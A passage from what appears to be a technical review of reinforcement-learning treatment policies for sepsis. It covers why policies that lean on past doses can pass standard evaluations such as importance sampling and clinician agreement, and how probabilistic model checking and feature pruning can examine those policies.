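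When Lu and colleagues retrained the same design from different random starting weights, the resulting policies gave noticeably different vasopressor doses but had similar estimated values. The policies without treatment history were especially sensitive to the starting weights. For the main comparison, the researchers trained each version five times and kept the policy with the highest estimated value, so chance may explain some of the gap in doses. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap was large and appeared with both the LSTM and the GRU.

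The policies that included past doses still made unsound recommendations. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, they were five to seven times as likely as clinicians to recommend vasopressors. For the sickest patients, they rarely chose the maximum doses that clinicians commonly gave. Lu and colleagues suspect that the policies did not properly account for severity, and including past doses alone can't correct that.

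### Insulin that is still working

In diabetes, for example, one insulin dose can change the effect of the next. Injected insulin keeps lowering blood glucose for hours, so a patient with a high reading may have taken a dose that has not yet had most of its effect. A second full dose could then push glucose dangerously low.

Insulin pumps use treatment history to estimate "insulin on board", the insulin still active from earlier doses. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a pump that assumes this amount declines steadily over a set duration. If the duration is 4 hours and the user took 10 units 2 hours ago, 5 units remain, and the pump subtracts them from the next correction dose. If the current glucose reading would otherwise require 6 units, this user gets 1 unit, while someone with the same reading and no recent insulin gets all 6. The pump's dosing depends on past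 treatment, but it does the opposite of copying, because a larger last dose reduces the next one.

The calculation is right only if the pump is set to the correct duration of insulin action. *A Comprehensive Review of the Evolution of Insulin Development* says that lispro, a rapid-acting insulin, acts for 3 to 4 hours. *Biological and Biosimilar Medicines in Contemporary Pharmacotherapy for Metabolic Syndrome* gives about 5 to 8 hours for regular human insulin, and longer for larger doses. If the 10 units in the example actually last 8 hours, 7.5 units remain after 2 hours. That is more than the 6 units needed for the reading, so the user needs no more insulin, but the pump still gives 1 unit. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* warns that setting the duration too short raises the risk of low blood glucose. According to *Interval Safety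 Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, there is no agreed standard for the duration, and many patients and clinicians set it too short.

### Fluid that has already accumulated

Earlier fluid also changes how a patient responds to more fluid. In *Attenuation of the plasma volume response to crystalloid fluid*, Hahn and O’Brien (2025) used measurements from 103 patients under anaesthesia for surgery to model how fluid moves through the body. They then simulated three rapid infusions of crystalloid, the usual salt-based fluid, each of 4 millilitres per kilogram over 7 minutes, with 5-minute gaps. The second infusion raised blood plasma volume 51 percent as much as the first, and the third 36 percent as much. In their model, fluid leaves the bloodstream faster when the plasma volume is already expanded, so part of each later infusion only replaces what is leaking out.

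These patients did not have sepsis, and the infusions were minutes apart, so the percentages don't apply to a policy that works in four-hour windows. However, studies of septic shock have found similar patterns. *Challenges in Septic Shock* reports that only 50 to 60 percent of patients respond to fluid at first, meaning that their hearts pump more blood after receiving it, and that about 25 percent stop responding after the initial treatment. The benefit can also fade quickly. *The time course of fluid responsiveness* describes a study in which 53 percent of patients with septic shock responded 10 minutes after the start of a 500-millilitre infusion, but only about half of those still did at 30 minutes. *Systematic assessment of fluid responsiveness during early septic shock resuscitation* explains that in patients who don't respond, more fluid may add to congestion and overload without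 improving blood flow.

Fluid overload builds up over days. *Effect of fluid overload on survival* lists fluid in the lungs and respiratory failure among its harms. *Fluid balance correlates with clinical course of multiple organ dysfunction syndrome* cites a study in which the total fluid balance 72 hours after admission to intensive care was associated with death, but the balance at 24 hours was not. If that pattern is real, running totals like those Lu and colleagues supplied are a better input for a sepsis policy than a single four-hour volume.

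The evidence that overload itself causes deaths is weaker. Sicker patients tend to get more fluid, and *Effect of fluid overload on survival* cites several studies that found no difference in mortality between restricted and liberal fluid treatment. In FEAST, a large trial in critically ill children, rapid infusions increased deaths, but *Haemodynamic assessment and support in sepsis and septic shock in resource-limited settings* notes that a later analysis of the trial pointed to cardiovascular collapse more than to overload as the cause. There is good evidence that past fluid changes the response to more fluid, but it is still uncertain how much a policy should limit further fluid after a patient has received a large volume.

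### Abrupt changes in vasopressor dose

A large change in vasopressor dose can itself be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) explains that sudden decreases are hazardous as well as sudden increases, because a rapid cut can cause acute low blood pressure. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine within seconds or minutes, so a new dose takes effect almost at once. Infused fluid has a half-life of hours, so sudden changes in fluid matter less.

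A policy can't limit how much the dose changes if it doesn't know the last dose. Jia and colleagues trained a policy by adapting the method of Raghu and colleagues, which did not use past doses as inputs, and applied it to the records of 2,160 test patients. They looked for the largest possible jump, between no vasopressor and the top dose level in a single step. Using the median dose of each level, this is a change of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. At least one such jump occurred in 2.6 percent of patients under the clinicians' actual treatment and in 35 percent under the policy's recommendations.

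They then made two changes to the learning problem. They added an input describing the change in vasopressor dose relative to the previous step, and they added a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

λ · max(|new dose − last dose| − 0.75, 0),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The results were as follows:

| | Clinicians | First policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the largest jump | 2.6% | 35% | 7.87% |
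| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy made far fewer extreme jumps and still had a higher estimated reward than the clinicians, though it lost most of the first policy's advantage over them. These rewards are estimates from a model fitted to the records, so they don't show that the first policy would have saved more patients. The modified policy also recommended vasopressors less often, which alone leaves fewer opportunities for jumps.

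The penalty covers only a narrow range of dose changes. Even a jump from the lowest non-zero dose level, whose median is 0.04, to the top level is a change of 0.746, just under the 0.75 threshold, so it is not penalized. The formula also takes the new dose to be whichever one the network ranks highest. A tiny adjustment to the network usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the penalty as published provides almost no signal for gradient-based training. The extra input may therefore have had more effect than the penalty, but Jia and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

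They also ranked the inputs by how much each helped predict whether each policy would recommend a vasopressor. They excluded the current vasopressor dose, and SOFA ranked first for both the clinicians and the modified policy. They took this as evidence that the policy relied on sensible clinical measurements. But the SOFA score includes vasopressor use, so its high rank could partly reflect the excluded dose.

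### A criterion for justified dependence

A policy's dependence on treatment history is justified if it meets two conditions:

- Past treatment changes the effect of the next treatment, or carries information about the patient's condition that the current measurements lack.
- That link holds in the setting where the policy will be used.

The last dose can meet the criterion whether it is a reason to lower the next dose or to keep it similar. Insulin still active from a large dose is a reason to give less, while the danger of abrupt changes is a reason to keep a vasopressor near its last level. Predicting the clinician's next dose isn't enough to meet the criterion, because routine can link one dose to the next without affecting what the patient needs.

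Using treatment history is justified in an insulin pump because earlier insulin changes the effect of the next dose. The justification holds for any user whose duration setting matches how long the insulin lasts.

The policy described earlier, which treats a large fluid volume as a sign of unmeasured severity, is a spurious case. Suppose that in the hospital where the policy was trained, 70 percent of patients who received a large volume were severely ill, compared with 20 percent of other patients with the same measurements. In a hospital that gives every patient a large volume on arrival, perhaps only 30 percent are severely ill, but the policy would treat all of them as if their risk were 70 percent. Its dependence on past fluid fails the second condition, even though it was well founded in the first hospital.

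The sepsis policy trained by Gross relied mainly on the previous fluid dose, and present evidence is not enough to tell whether it should have. The reliance could be sound, because earlier fluid changes the effect of more fluid. Gross claims only that the policy "may have learned" a simple dosing rule.

This is hard to settle with the ICU-Sepsis simulator. Choudhary and colleagues built each of its states from a cluster of similar four-hour windows and described the state by the cluster's average on 47 features, including the previous fluid dose. Two clusters are very unlikely to match on every feature except that dose, so the simulator offers no equivalent of two patients in the same condition with different treatment histories. The policy may therefore use the dose only to tell clusters apart. The simulator's records also come from a single hospital, so good results in it can't show that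 the link between past fluid and the right dose holds elsewhere.

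## Why do standard scores miss the problem?

Researchers usually judge a treatment policy by one or more of four scores: its agreement with clinicians on held-out patients, its average reward in the training environment, an estimate of its value from hospital records, and a plot of mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses. A policy that copies the last treatment can do well on each of these scores if the last treatment was usually a good guide to the next one in the data behind it.

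Suppose each patient needs one decision between two actions. The right action gives a 0.90 chance of survival and the wrong one 0.60. One policy reads the patient's condition and always picks the right action. The other repeats the last dose, which matches the right action with probability q, so its survival rate is

0.90q + 0.60(1 − q) = 0.60 + 0.30q.

| q | Policy that reads the condition | Policy that repeats the last dose |
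|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.885 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

At q = 1 the two policies choose the same action for every patient, so no amount of data from that setting can distinguish them. At q = 0.95 they differ for one patient in 20, and a trial would need about 6,700 patients per policy for an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. At q = 0.60 about 140 per policy would be enough, but a hospital where q is 0.95 doesn't have that patient population.

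### Agreement with clinicians

The simplest score compares a policy's choices with what clinicians did. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tests a reinforcement-learning method on MIMIC-III. Because testing on live patients is impossible, it reports three versions of this score: how often the policy picks the clinician's action, how much probability the policy gives that action, and how far its probabilities for all 25 actions differ from the clinicians'.

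If clinicians always choose correctly in the example above, the copier's agreement with them is q. When measurements are noisy, copying can score higher than reading the condition, as in the earlier two-dose example, where copying scored 90 percent and reading the condition scored 80 percent. We should therefore expect high agreement from a copier wherever clinicians tend to repeat doses.

Agreement can also be high because the input contains the answer. In sepsis data that record the fluid given in each four-hour window, careless alignment of inputs and actions puts the dose the policy is supposed to choose into its input. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) removed the four-hourly fluid volume from their inputs because it is part of the action, as they report in *Position*, a critical review of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions.

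Scores based on agreement with clinicians also count the clinician's action as correct whatever the reason for it. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines vasopressor withdrawal. Clinicians often stop these drugs when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and the records have no label that distinguishes this from stopping because the patient has recovered. In the studies it cites, between 0 and 84 percent of intensive-care deaths followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. A policy trained on such records may learn to stop vasopressors in patients who are getting worse, and the average error between its doses and the clinicians' will not reveal the mistake. Agreement scores miss both this fault and the separate fault of copying the last dose.

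### Average reward in the training environment

A simulator's score, like the reward used in training, falls only if copying past treatment harms simulated patients. Gross's sepsis policy reached the maximum score in ICU-Sepsis, but policies that rely on very different inputs could get the same score.

Beating a random policy is also weak evidence against copying. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) trained sepsis policies on the records of 5,000 patients and scored them in simulated runs that started from the states of held-out patients. A random policy averaged −8.27, well below the clinicians and every learned policy, and the paper takes this gap as a sign that the algorithms learned useful treatment structure. But in the example with two actions, random choice saves 75 percent of patients, and the copier beats it even at q = 0.60.

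That study also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.7 per window to emphasize short-term effects, so a reward 12 windows later counts for only 1.4 percent of its value. If a copier's main fault is changing the dose too late, much of the resulting harm could occur in later windows that barely affect the score.

Simulators built from hospital records can also greatly overestimate a policy's value. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a policy from the records of 19,275 sepsis patients, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. Under the clinicians' treatment, 21 percent of patients died, which gives a value of about 30 after discounting. A model fitted to the records estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. If every patient survived, the value would be about 50. Reaching 70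 would also require patients to leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time.

### Off-policy evaluation and its formula

Off-policy evaluation avoids simulated patients by estimating a policy's value from the records of patients whom clinicians treated. Its basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that look like the new policy's work:

V̂ = (1/N) Σₙ wₙRₙ, where wₙ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ).

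N is the number of records and Rₙ is the total reward in record n. The weight wₙ is the product of one ratio for each time step t. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy π would choose the recorded treatment aₜ in state sₜ, divided by the clinicians' probability b of choosing it. If the new policy is twice as likely as the clinicians to choose the recorded treatment at both steps of a two-step record, that record has a weight of 4.

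A deterministic policy gives one treatment a probability of 1 and all others 0. A single mismatch therefore sets a record's weight to zero, so only records that match the policy at every step affect the estimate.

Evaluating a policy only on records that match it at every step favours the persistence rule, which always repeats the last dose. If clinicians repeat the last dose 90 percent of the time and the steps are independent, the rule matches 0.9¹², or about 28 percent, of 12-step records. A policy that matches clinicians at 80 percent of steps matches only 0.8¹², or about 7 percent. The persistence rule's estimate therefore uses about four times as many patients and will tend to look more reliable, even though treatment never changed for any of those patients.

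In real data, the number of patients whose treatment matches a learned policy throughout can be very small. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, and on average only 25 of them had treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. The matching patients stayed for 3.7 time windows on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action in each state matched the treatment of only 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues did not test the persistence rule.

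### What the weights can and cannot correct

Importance sampling corrects for any bias from keeping only patients whose treatment never changed if two conditions hold. The clinicians' probabilities of choosing each treatment must be known exactly, given everything that affected both their choices and the outcome, and clinicians must sometimes have given each treatment that the new policy would choose. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repeated samples.

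Suppose 80 percent of patients are stable and 20 percent are unstable throughout 12 windows. In each window, clinicians repeat the last dose for 95 percent of the stable patients and 70 percent of the unstable ones, so the overall rate is still 90 percent. If the dose never changed, 95 percent of stable patients and 60 percent of unstable ones would survive. The true value of the persistence rule is therefore 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 0.60 = 0.88.

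Among 1,000 records, about 432 stable patients and 3 unstable ones never had their dose changed. With the correct probabilities, each of these stable patients gets a weight of 1/0.95¹², or 1.85, and each of these unstable patients gets 1/0.70¹², or 72. The estimate averages 0.88, the correct value, but its information about the 200 unstable patients comes almost entirely from three people. If one more of the three dies, the estimate falls by 7 percentage points.

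Researchers usually don't know the clinicians' probabilities, so they estimate them from the same records. Suppose the records don't show which patients are unstable. The best estimate is then that clinicians repeat the dose 90 percent of the time for every patient, so every matching record gets the same weight of 3.5. The formula now gives a survival rate of 146 percent. Weighted importance sampling, a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, gives a more believable 95 percent. That is still 7 points too high, because nearly all the patients with matching records were stable. More records wouldn't help, since 90 percent is already the correct average.

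Even with perfect weights, the estimate of a policy's value applies only to hospitals like the one that produced the records. If q is 0.95 there, a perfect estimate for the copier is 0.885. The same policy scores 0.78 in a hospital where q is 0.60, but the formula would not show this.

### How the estimators have performed

Researchers have developed other estimators, mainly to reduce the noise. Doubly robust estimators start from a fitted model's predictions and use weighted records to correct the model's errors. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, explain that importance sampling is especially noisy when the new policy differs greatly from the clinicians' and when there are many time steps. They propose another estimator to reduce this variance, and claim that their learned policy can greatly reduce mortality. Lower variance doesn't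 supply the missing information on unstable patients in the example above, so a low-variance estimate isn't enough to support such a claim.

Some estimators give high scores to plainly bad policies. When Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted form of importance sampling, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared to outperform the clinicians, the learned policy and random treatment. Only patients who had received neither treatment had records that matched this policy, and they were less ill to begin with. The learned policy scored highest with a weighted doubly robust estimator, but that method uses the same kind of fitted model that had overestimated the policy's value.

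In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) object that the problem would remain even if the clinicians' policy were known. A policy that withheld treatment from all critical patients would match almost none of the records of patients who died, because clinicians rarely withhold it. Those records would get weights near zero, so most of the negative rewards would barely count toward the policy's score.

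This is consistent with importance sampling being unbiased when the probabilities are known, because unbiased means correct on average over many samples, and a researcher may have only one. Suppose clinicians withhold treatment from one critical patient in 500. A test set with 100 critical patients will contain no untreated one 82 percent of the time, and the weighted estimate will then rest entirely on milder cases. When an untreated critical patient does appear, their enormous weight pulls the estimate down. If clinicians never withheld treatment from such patients, even averaging over many samples would not give the correct value.

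Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on MIMIC-III sepsis data to find out how much a policy's ranking depends on which score is used. The table shows six of the ten policies from one comparison, where the reward was based on the NEWS2 score and death. F1 measures agreement with clinicians from 0 to 1, and higher values are better in every column.

| Policy | Agreement (F1) | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
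|---|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 0.20 | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Always the maximum dose | 0.02 | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Never treat | 0.20 | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 0.31 | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.06 | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 0.34 | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Giving everyone the maximum dose ranked second of the ten under the doubly robust estimator but second to last under weighted importance sampling. Implicit Q-learning, which is designed to stay close to the recorded treatments, agreed most with clinicians but scored lowest under weighted importance sampling. Random treatment scored higher than imitating clinicians under both estimators, though the difference under weighted importance sampling is within the spread of the imitation result (±0.41).

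Luo and colleagues argue that every study should include simple baselines like these, because a score that favours random treatment is a sign that the evaluation is flawed. Their baselines included random, zero, maximum and alternating doses, but not the persistence rule. Without it, a reader can't tell how much of a learned policy's score could be achieved by simply repeating the previous dose.

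Estimates can also be too imprecise to separate very different policies. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it, on an outcome scale based on SOFA where lower values are better. One estimator gave the two policies values of 66.29 and 67.15, with overlapping 95 percent confidence intervals. The paper's own estimator, which allows for treatments missing from the records, gave 62.10 and 68.63, with intervals that did not overlap. Whether fluid appeared to matter therefore depended on an assumption about the missing treatments. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* also found overlapping intervals when it compared behavioural cloning with two reinforcement-learning methods using two estimators. If those scores can't separate a policy that imitates clinicians from policies that depart from them,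 they are unlikely to show which imitators follow past treatment instead of the patient's condition. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that retrained sepsis policies gave different doses but had similar estimated values.

One of the two estimators in that comparison was fitted Q evaluation, which discards no records. It trains a model to predict the total reward from giving a treatment now and following the new policy afterwards, then averages the predictions. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) still uses this method, training three such models per policy from different random starting points and applying them to 500 test patients. Comparing the three helps expose chance variation in training, but they all learn from the same records, so any bias in those records would affect all three.

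*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drug treatment after stroke in a registry of 129,000 patients, suggests how misleading standard scores can be. Importance sampling was unusable because its weights left an effective sample of only 0.21 percent. Fitted Q evaluation gave the learned policy a small advantage of 0.0069 over current treatment (p = 0.048), which rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when an intermediate reward for avoiding early deterioration was added. The study attributes the apparent gain to confounding, meaning that something affected both the clinicians' choices and the patients' outcomes, so even the second result is not strong evidence of a better policy. The policy's own value predictions were more misleading still, at 5 to 131 times the estimates from fitted Q evaluation.

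### Mortality and the dose gap

For the last score, which needs no weights, researchers plot mortality against the difference between the dose a policy recommends for each patient and the dose the clinician gave. The curve is often U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the difference is zero. This looks like evidence that patients do best when the clinician's dose matches the policy's.

Gottesman and colleagues drew these plots for their learned policy, random doses and no treatment. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

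The no-treatment policy's gap is the dose the clinician gave, so it is larger for sicker patients, who get higher doses and die more often. The other curves look similar because of how researchers code the doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every level except the top one is close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommends the top level, its gap is nearly the same as the no-treatment policy's.

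A policy that copies past treatment would probably pass this test too. For the persistence rule, which repeats the last dose, the gap is the change in dose since the last window. It is zero for patients on steady treatment, including the many who receive none and tend to be the least ill. Patients whose dose has just risen sharply are probably deteriorating. Those whose dose has just fallen sharply were recently on a high dose and may be recovering, or may be dying after a decision to stop treatment. Both groups are likely to have higher mortality than patients who needed little treatment throughout, which would produce a U shape even if repeating the dose helped nobody.

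### A deployed sepsis predictor, rescored

Evaluation of the Epic sepsis model, a widely used prediction model, has had a similar weakness. The model estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes so that staff can act early, but it doesn't recommend treatment. The usual way to score such a model includes predictions made after clinicians have begun to suspect sepsis, when their orders are already in the record.

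In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) rescored the model on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took the highest risk score in each hospitalization up to a cut-off, and moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

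| Predictions included | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 87% | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% | 8% | 38% |
| Before any sign of clinical suspicion as well | 47% | 5% | 20% |

With the earliest cut-off, the model ranked patients slightly worse than guessing. About 5 percent of its alerts were correct, no better than picking patients at random, since 4.9 percent of all hospitalizations involved sepsis. The second cut-off was not strict enough, because in 85 percent of sepsis cases clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

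The fall doesn't prove that the model was following clinicians' orders. Earlier predictions also draw on less information about the patient, and early sepsis may be harder to recognize. The result also depends on the choice of cut-off. When Kamran and colleagues excluded only predictions made after antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 55 percent. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release that the team suspected some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. A spokesperson for Epic replied that other organizations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows and published positive effects on patient outcomes. Those results could be genuine without showing that the model detects sepsis before clinicians do, since an alert may help by prompting staff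 to act on a suspicion they already have.

### Current recommendations

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sets out six stages of evidence that a policy needs before hospitals can trust it. Researchers first justify the states, actions and rewards, then check whether the records can support the comparison. Estimates of the policy's value come third, followed by stress tests, prospective studies and monitoring after deployment.

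Zhao recommends using several estimators, along with effective sample sizes, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. Agreement between estimators is a useful diagnostic, but they may all share a false assumption. Reporting the effective sample size would have shown that the 2018 study had only 25 matching patients, but it would not expose a copier, which tends to match more records than other policies do. Older advice from Gottesman and colleagues could even favour copiers. They recommend evaluating policies that stay close to clinicians' practice because the records contain more evidence about them.

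Testing on data from later years and other hospitals is more promising, because q may differ there. Zhao warns that the usual random split of patients into training and test sets hides differences in practice between institutions and changes over time. A second hospital helps only if its doctors repeat doses less often or for different reasons. If both hospitals follow the same routine, a policy that copies past doses will pass the test at both.

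Prospective studies often begin with a silent trial, in which the policy makes recommendations that clinicians never see. Zhao notes that a policy must stay accurate in the states its own actions lead to. A silent trial can't test this because clinicians still choose every dose. A policy that copies past treatment could therefore do well for the whole trial and begin to fail only when its own doses enter the record.

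## How does model checking examine a learned policy?

Unlike a silent trial, probabilistic model checking can show what happens once a policy's own doses start to affect the patient, provided that researchers have a mathematical model of how patients respond to treatment. Given a model with known transition probabilities and a precisely stated property, such as "the patient eventually survives", the method computes the probability that the property holds. Gross used Storm, a program that Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) present in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*.

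### A model small enough to solve by hand

Gross illustrates the method with a toy model of four states. The patient starts in state 0 and may pass through state 1. The other two states are survival and death.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a0 | state 1 (0.7), survival (0.3) |
| 0 | a1 | state 1 (0.4), death (0.6) |
| 1 | a0 | survival (0.8), death (0.2) |

This model has no single survival probability, because the outcome depends on the choice between a0 and a1 in state 0. A policy fixes the action in every state, leaving only the random transitions, and the resulting model is the induced Markov chain.

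If the policy picks a0, the patient survives directly with probability 0.3 or through state 1 with probability 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.56, for a total of 0.86. If it picks a1, the patient can survive only through state 1, with probability 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.32. These are the only two policies, so the highest possible survival probability is 0.86 and the lowest is 0.32. Storm can compute the same two limits for models with far too many policies to list.

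In general, the survival probabilities follow from the same equation for V(s) that the AI Clinician used, with a reward of 1 for survival, 0 for death and no discounting. Each state has its own equation. The program can solve the toy model's equations backwards from the end. In larger models, patients can return to earlier states, so the program has to solve all the equations together.

A simulation would only estimate the answer. With 1,000 simulated patients, the standard error of the 0.86 estimate would be about 1.1 percentage points, and an event that affects one patient in 100,000 would probably not appear among them. The equations include every possible course, however rare.

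### Two operators for stating the property

Storm accepts properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for the probabilities of sequences of events. PCTL formulas refer to labels on the states, such as "survived" or "high_sofa", which Gross attached to states with a SOFA score in the top quarter. Two of its operators matter here:

- *Eventually* (◊). The formula ◊ survived is true if the patient reaches a state with the label "survived" at any point. The query P=?(◊ survived) therefore asks for the survival probability.
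- *Until* (U). The formula φ₁ U φ₂ is true if φ₁ holds in every state until the patient reaches one where φ₂ holds. The query P=?(¬high_sofa U survived), where ¬ means "not", asks how likely a patient is to survive without ever having a high SOFA score.

If state 1 in the toy model has a high SOFA score, the first query gives 0.86 under a0 and the second gives 0.3. More than half of the patients survive only after severe organ failure. A reward of 1 for survival would not reveal this, because both groups of survivors get the same reward.

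*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) used an "until" query on a policy for ordering platelets, a blood product that expires within about five days. The probability of running out within 200 steps, or 100 days, was 2.9 percent, and the probability of running out without stock first falling below five units was 1.5 percent. About half of the shortages would therefore come without a low-stock warning.

A query can also set a threshold. For example, P≥0.85(◊ survived) is true under a0 and false under a1. If the labels include the treatment the policy chooses in each state, a query can combine treatment with the patient's condition. Gross suggests, for example, asking how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure.

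### Building the chain from a neural network

The sepsis policy is a neural network, so its actions are not listed in a table. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, introduced the tool that connects such networks to Storm. It builds the induced Markov chain in these steps:

1. Start at the model's initial state.
2. Feed the features of that state into the network and read off its action.
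3. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability, and ignore the other actions.
4. Label the state according to its clinical features.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new state until no new state appears.
6. Pass the finished chain and the PCTL property to Storm.

For the toy policy that picks a0, the tool starts at state 0 and adds state 1 and survival. From state 1 it adds death, and then there are no new states to add. The resulting chain does not include action a1.

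Steps 2 and 4 need a lookup table because the ICU-Sepsis model identifies each state only by a number, while the network takes 47 clinical features as input. Gross explains that writing all the features into the model would produce several-gigabyte files that would exhaust the model checker's memory. COOL-MC instead looks up the features whenever the network or a labelling rule needs them.

Leaving out unreachable states can make a large model manageable. The full platelet model has 1,684,220 states, but the chain for the stockout query has only 5,209. The reduction is smaller when a policy can still reach most states. Gross and colleagues tested a game of avoiding obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The full model, with 119 million transitions, exhausted their laptop's memory. The chain still had a million states but only 29 million transitions, and the tool built it in 52 minutes and checked it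 in 4. The method failed on a 12 × 12 grid.

Building the chain doesn't require knowing the network's internal structure, so the tool works with any type of network. But the results apply only to the policy used to build the chain, so researchers have to build and check a new chain after retraining.

### Feature pruning

The induced chain shows what happens to patients under a policy, but not which inputs led to the policy's choices. To find those inputs, *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) combines model checking with pruning, the removal of connections from a network.

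A network's first layer multiplies its inputs f₁, …, f_d by a matrix of weights W⁽¹⁾. Column i of this matrix contains all the weights applied to input fᵢ. Feature pruning sets that whole column to zero:

W⁽¹⁾ⱼᵢ = 0 for every neuron j in the first layer.

The rest of the network stays the same. Researchers then rebuild the chain with the pruned network and repeat the query. The input's pruning score is the change in the answer.

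Suppose the toy policy is a single-layer network with two inputs, the previous fluid level and lactate. The score for a0 is the fluid level, the score for a1 is half the lactate value, and the policy picks the action with the higher score. In state 0, the fluid level is 2 and lactate is 3.

| Network | Score for a0 | Score for a1 | Action | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1.5 | a0 | 0.86 |
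| Fluid level pruned | 0 | 1.5 | a1 | 0.32 |
| Lactate pruned | 2 | 0 | a0 | 0.86 |

The previous fluid level has a pruning score of 0.86 − 0.32 = 0.54, and lactate has a score of 0. The policy still uses lactate in its calculation, and a value above 4 would change the action, but no patient in this model has a value that high.

Setting an input's weights to zero has the same effect as always feeding the network zero for that input. If that input is the previous fluid dose in millilitres, the pruned policy therefore acts as if no patient had received any fluid.

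The pruning score measures the change in outcome and can miss a change in treatment. If a1 also gave a survival probability of 0.86, pruning the fluid level would still change the action, but the score would be 0. This can happen in practice when several actions are about equally good. In the platelet study, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, which affected 11.8 percent of the states. The probability of running out barely moved, from 2.9 to 2.87 percent. (This method of swapping actions and checking again comes from Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, where a language model reasons about alternatives to a policy's unsafe actions.)

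Gross and Spieker first tested feature pruning on five simulated tasks and reported one pruned input for each. In an obstacle-avoidance task, removing one position coordinate cut the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. In a taxi task, removing a coordinate of the passenger's location left the probability of completing two jobs at 1. These results show that inputs can differ greatly in importance, but one input per task is not enough to rank them.

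The platelet study pruned each input in turn and found that the inputs' ranking by importance depends on the query. Pruning the input for the amount of the freshest stock raised the probability of running out more than elevenfold, to about a third, but slightly lowered the probability of overfilling the store. The amount of the oldest stock mattered most for overfilling.

In that model, each day's order arrives the next morning as the freshest stock, so this input equals the size of the policy's previous order. It makes sense for the policy to depend heavily on its last action, because the units it ordered are now on the shelf and reduce the need for more. A high pruning score for a past action is therefore not evidence of a fault.

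### Permutation importance as a state label

Pruning gives one score for the whole policy. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis* makes a useful distinction here.

The 2025 paper *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* separates global explanations, which cover a whole policy, from local ones, which cover its decision in a single state. Permutation importance can provide local explanations. It shuffles one input's values across states, keeps the other inputs and the network unchanged, and measures how often the policy's action changes.

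Suppose state 1 in the toy model has a previous fluid level of 0 and a lactate of 2. If states 0 and 1 swap previous fluid levels, the scores in state 0 become 0 for a0 and 1.5 for a1, so the action changes to a1. If they swap lactate values, the scores become 2 for a0 and 1 for a1, so the action stays a0. The previous fluid level therefore ranks first in state 0. No input ranks first in state 1 because only one action is allowed there.

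The two methods can disagree. If the fluid level in state 1 were 3 instead of 0, swapping would leave the action in state 0 unchanged, but the pruning score would still be 0.54.

COOL-MC can store the ranking as a label. It would give state 0 the label "imp_fluid", meaning that fluid is the most important input there, and PCTL queries could then use that label like any other. Gross credits this step to Gross and Spieker (2025), in *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations*. In the toy model under a0,

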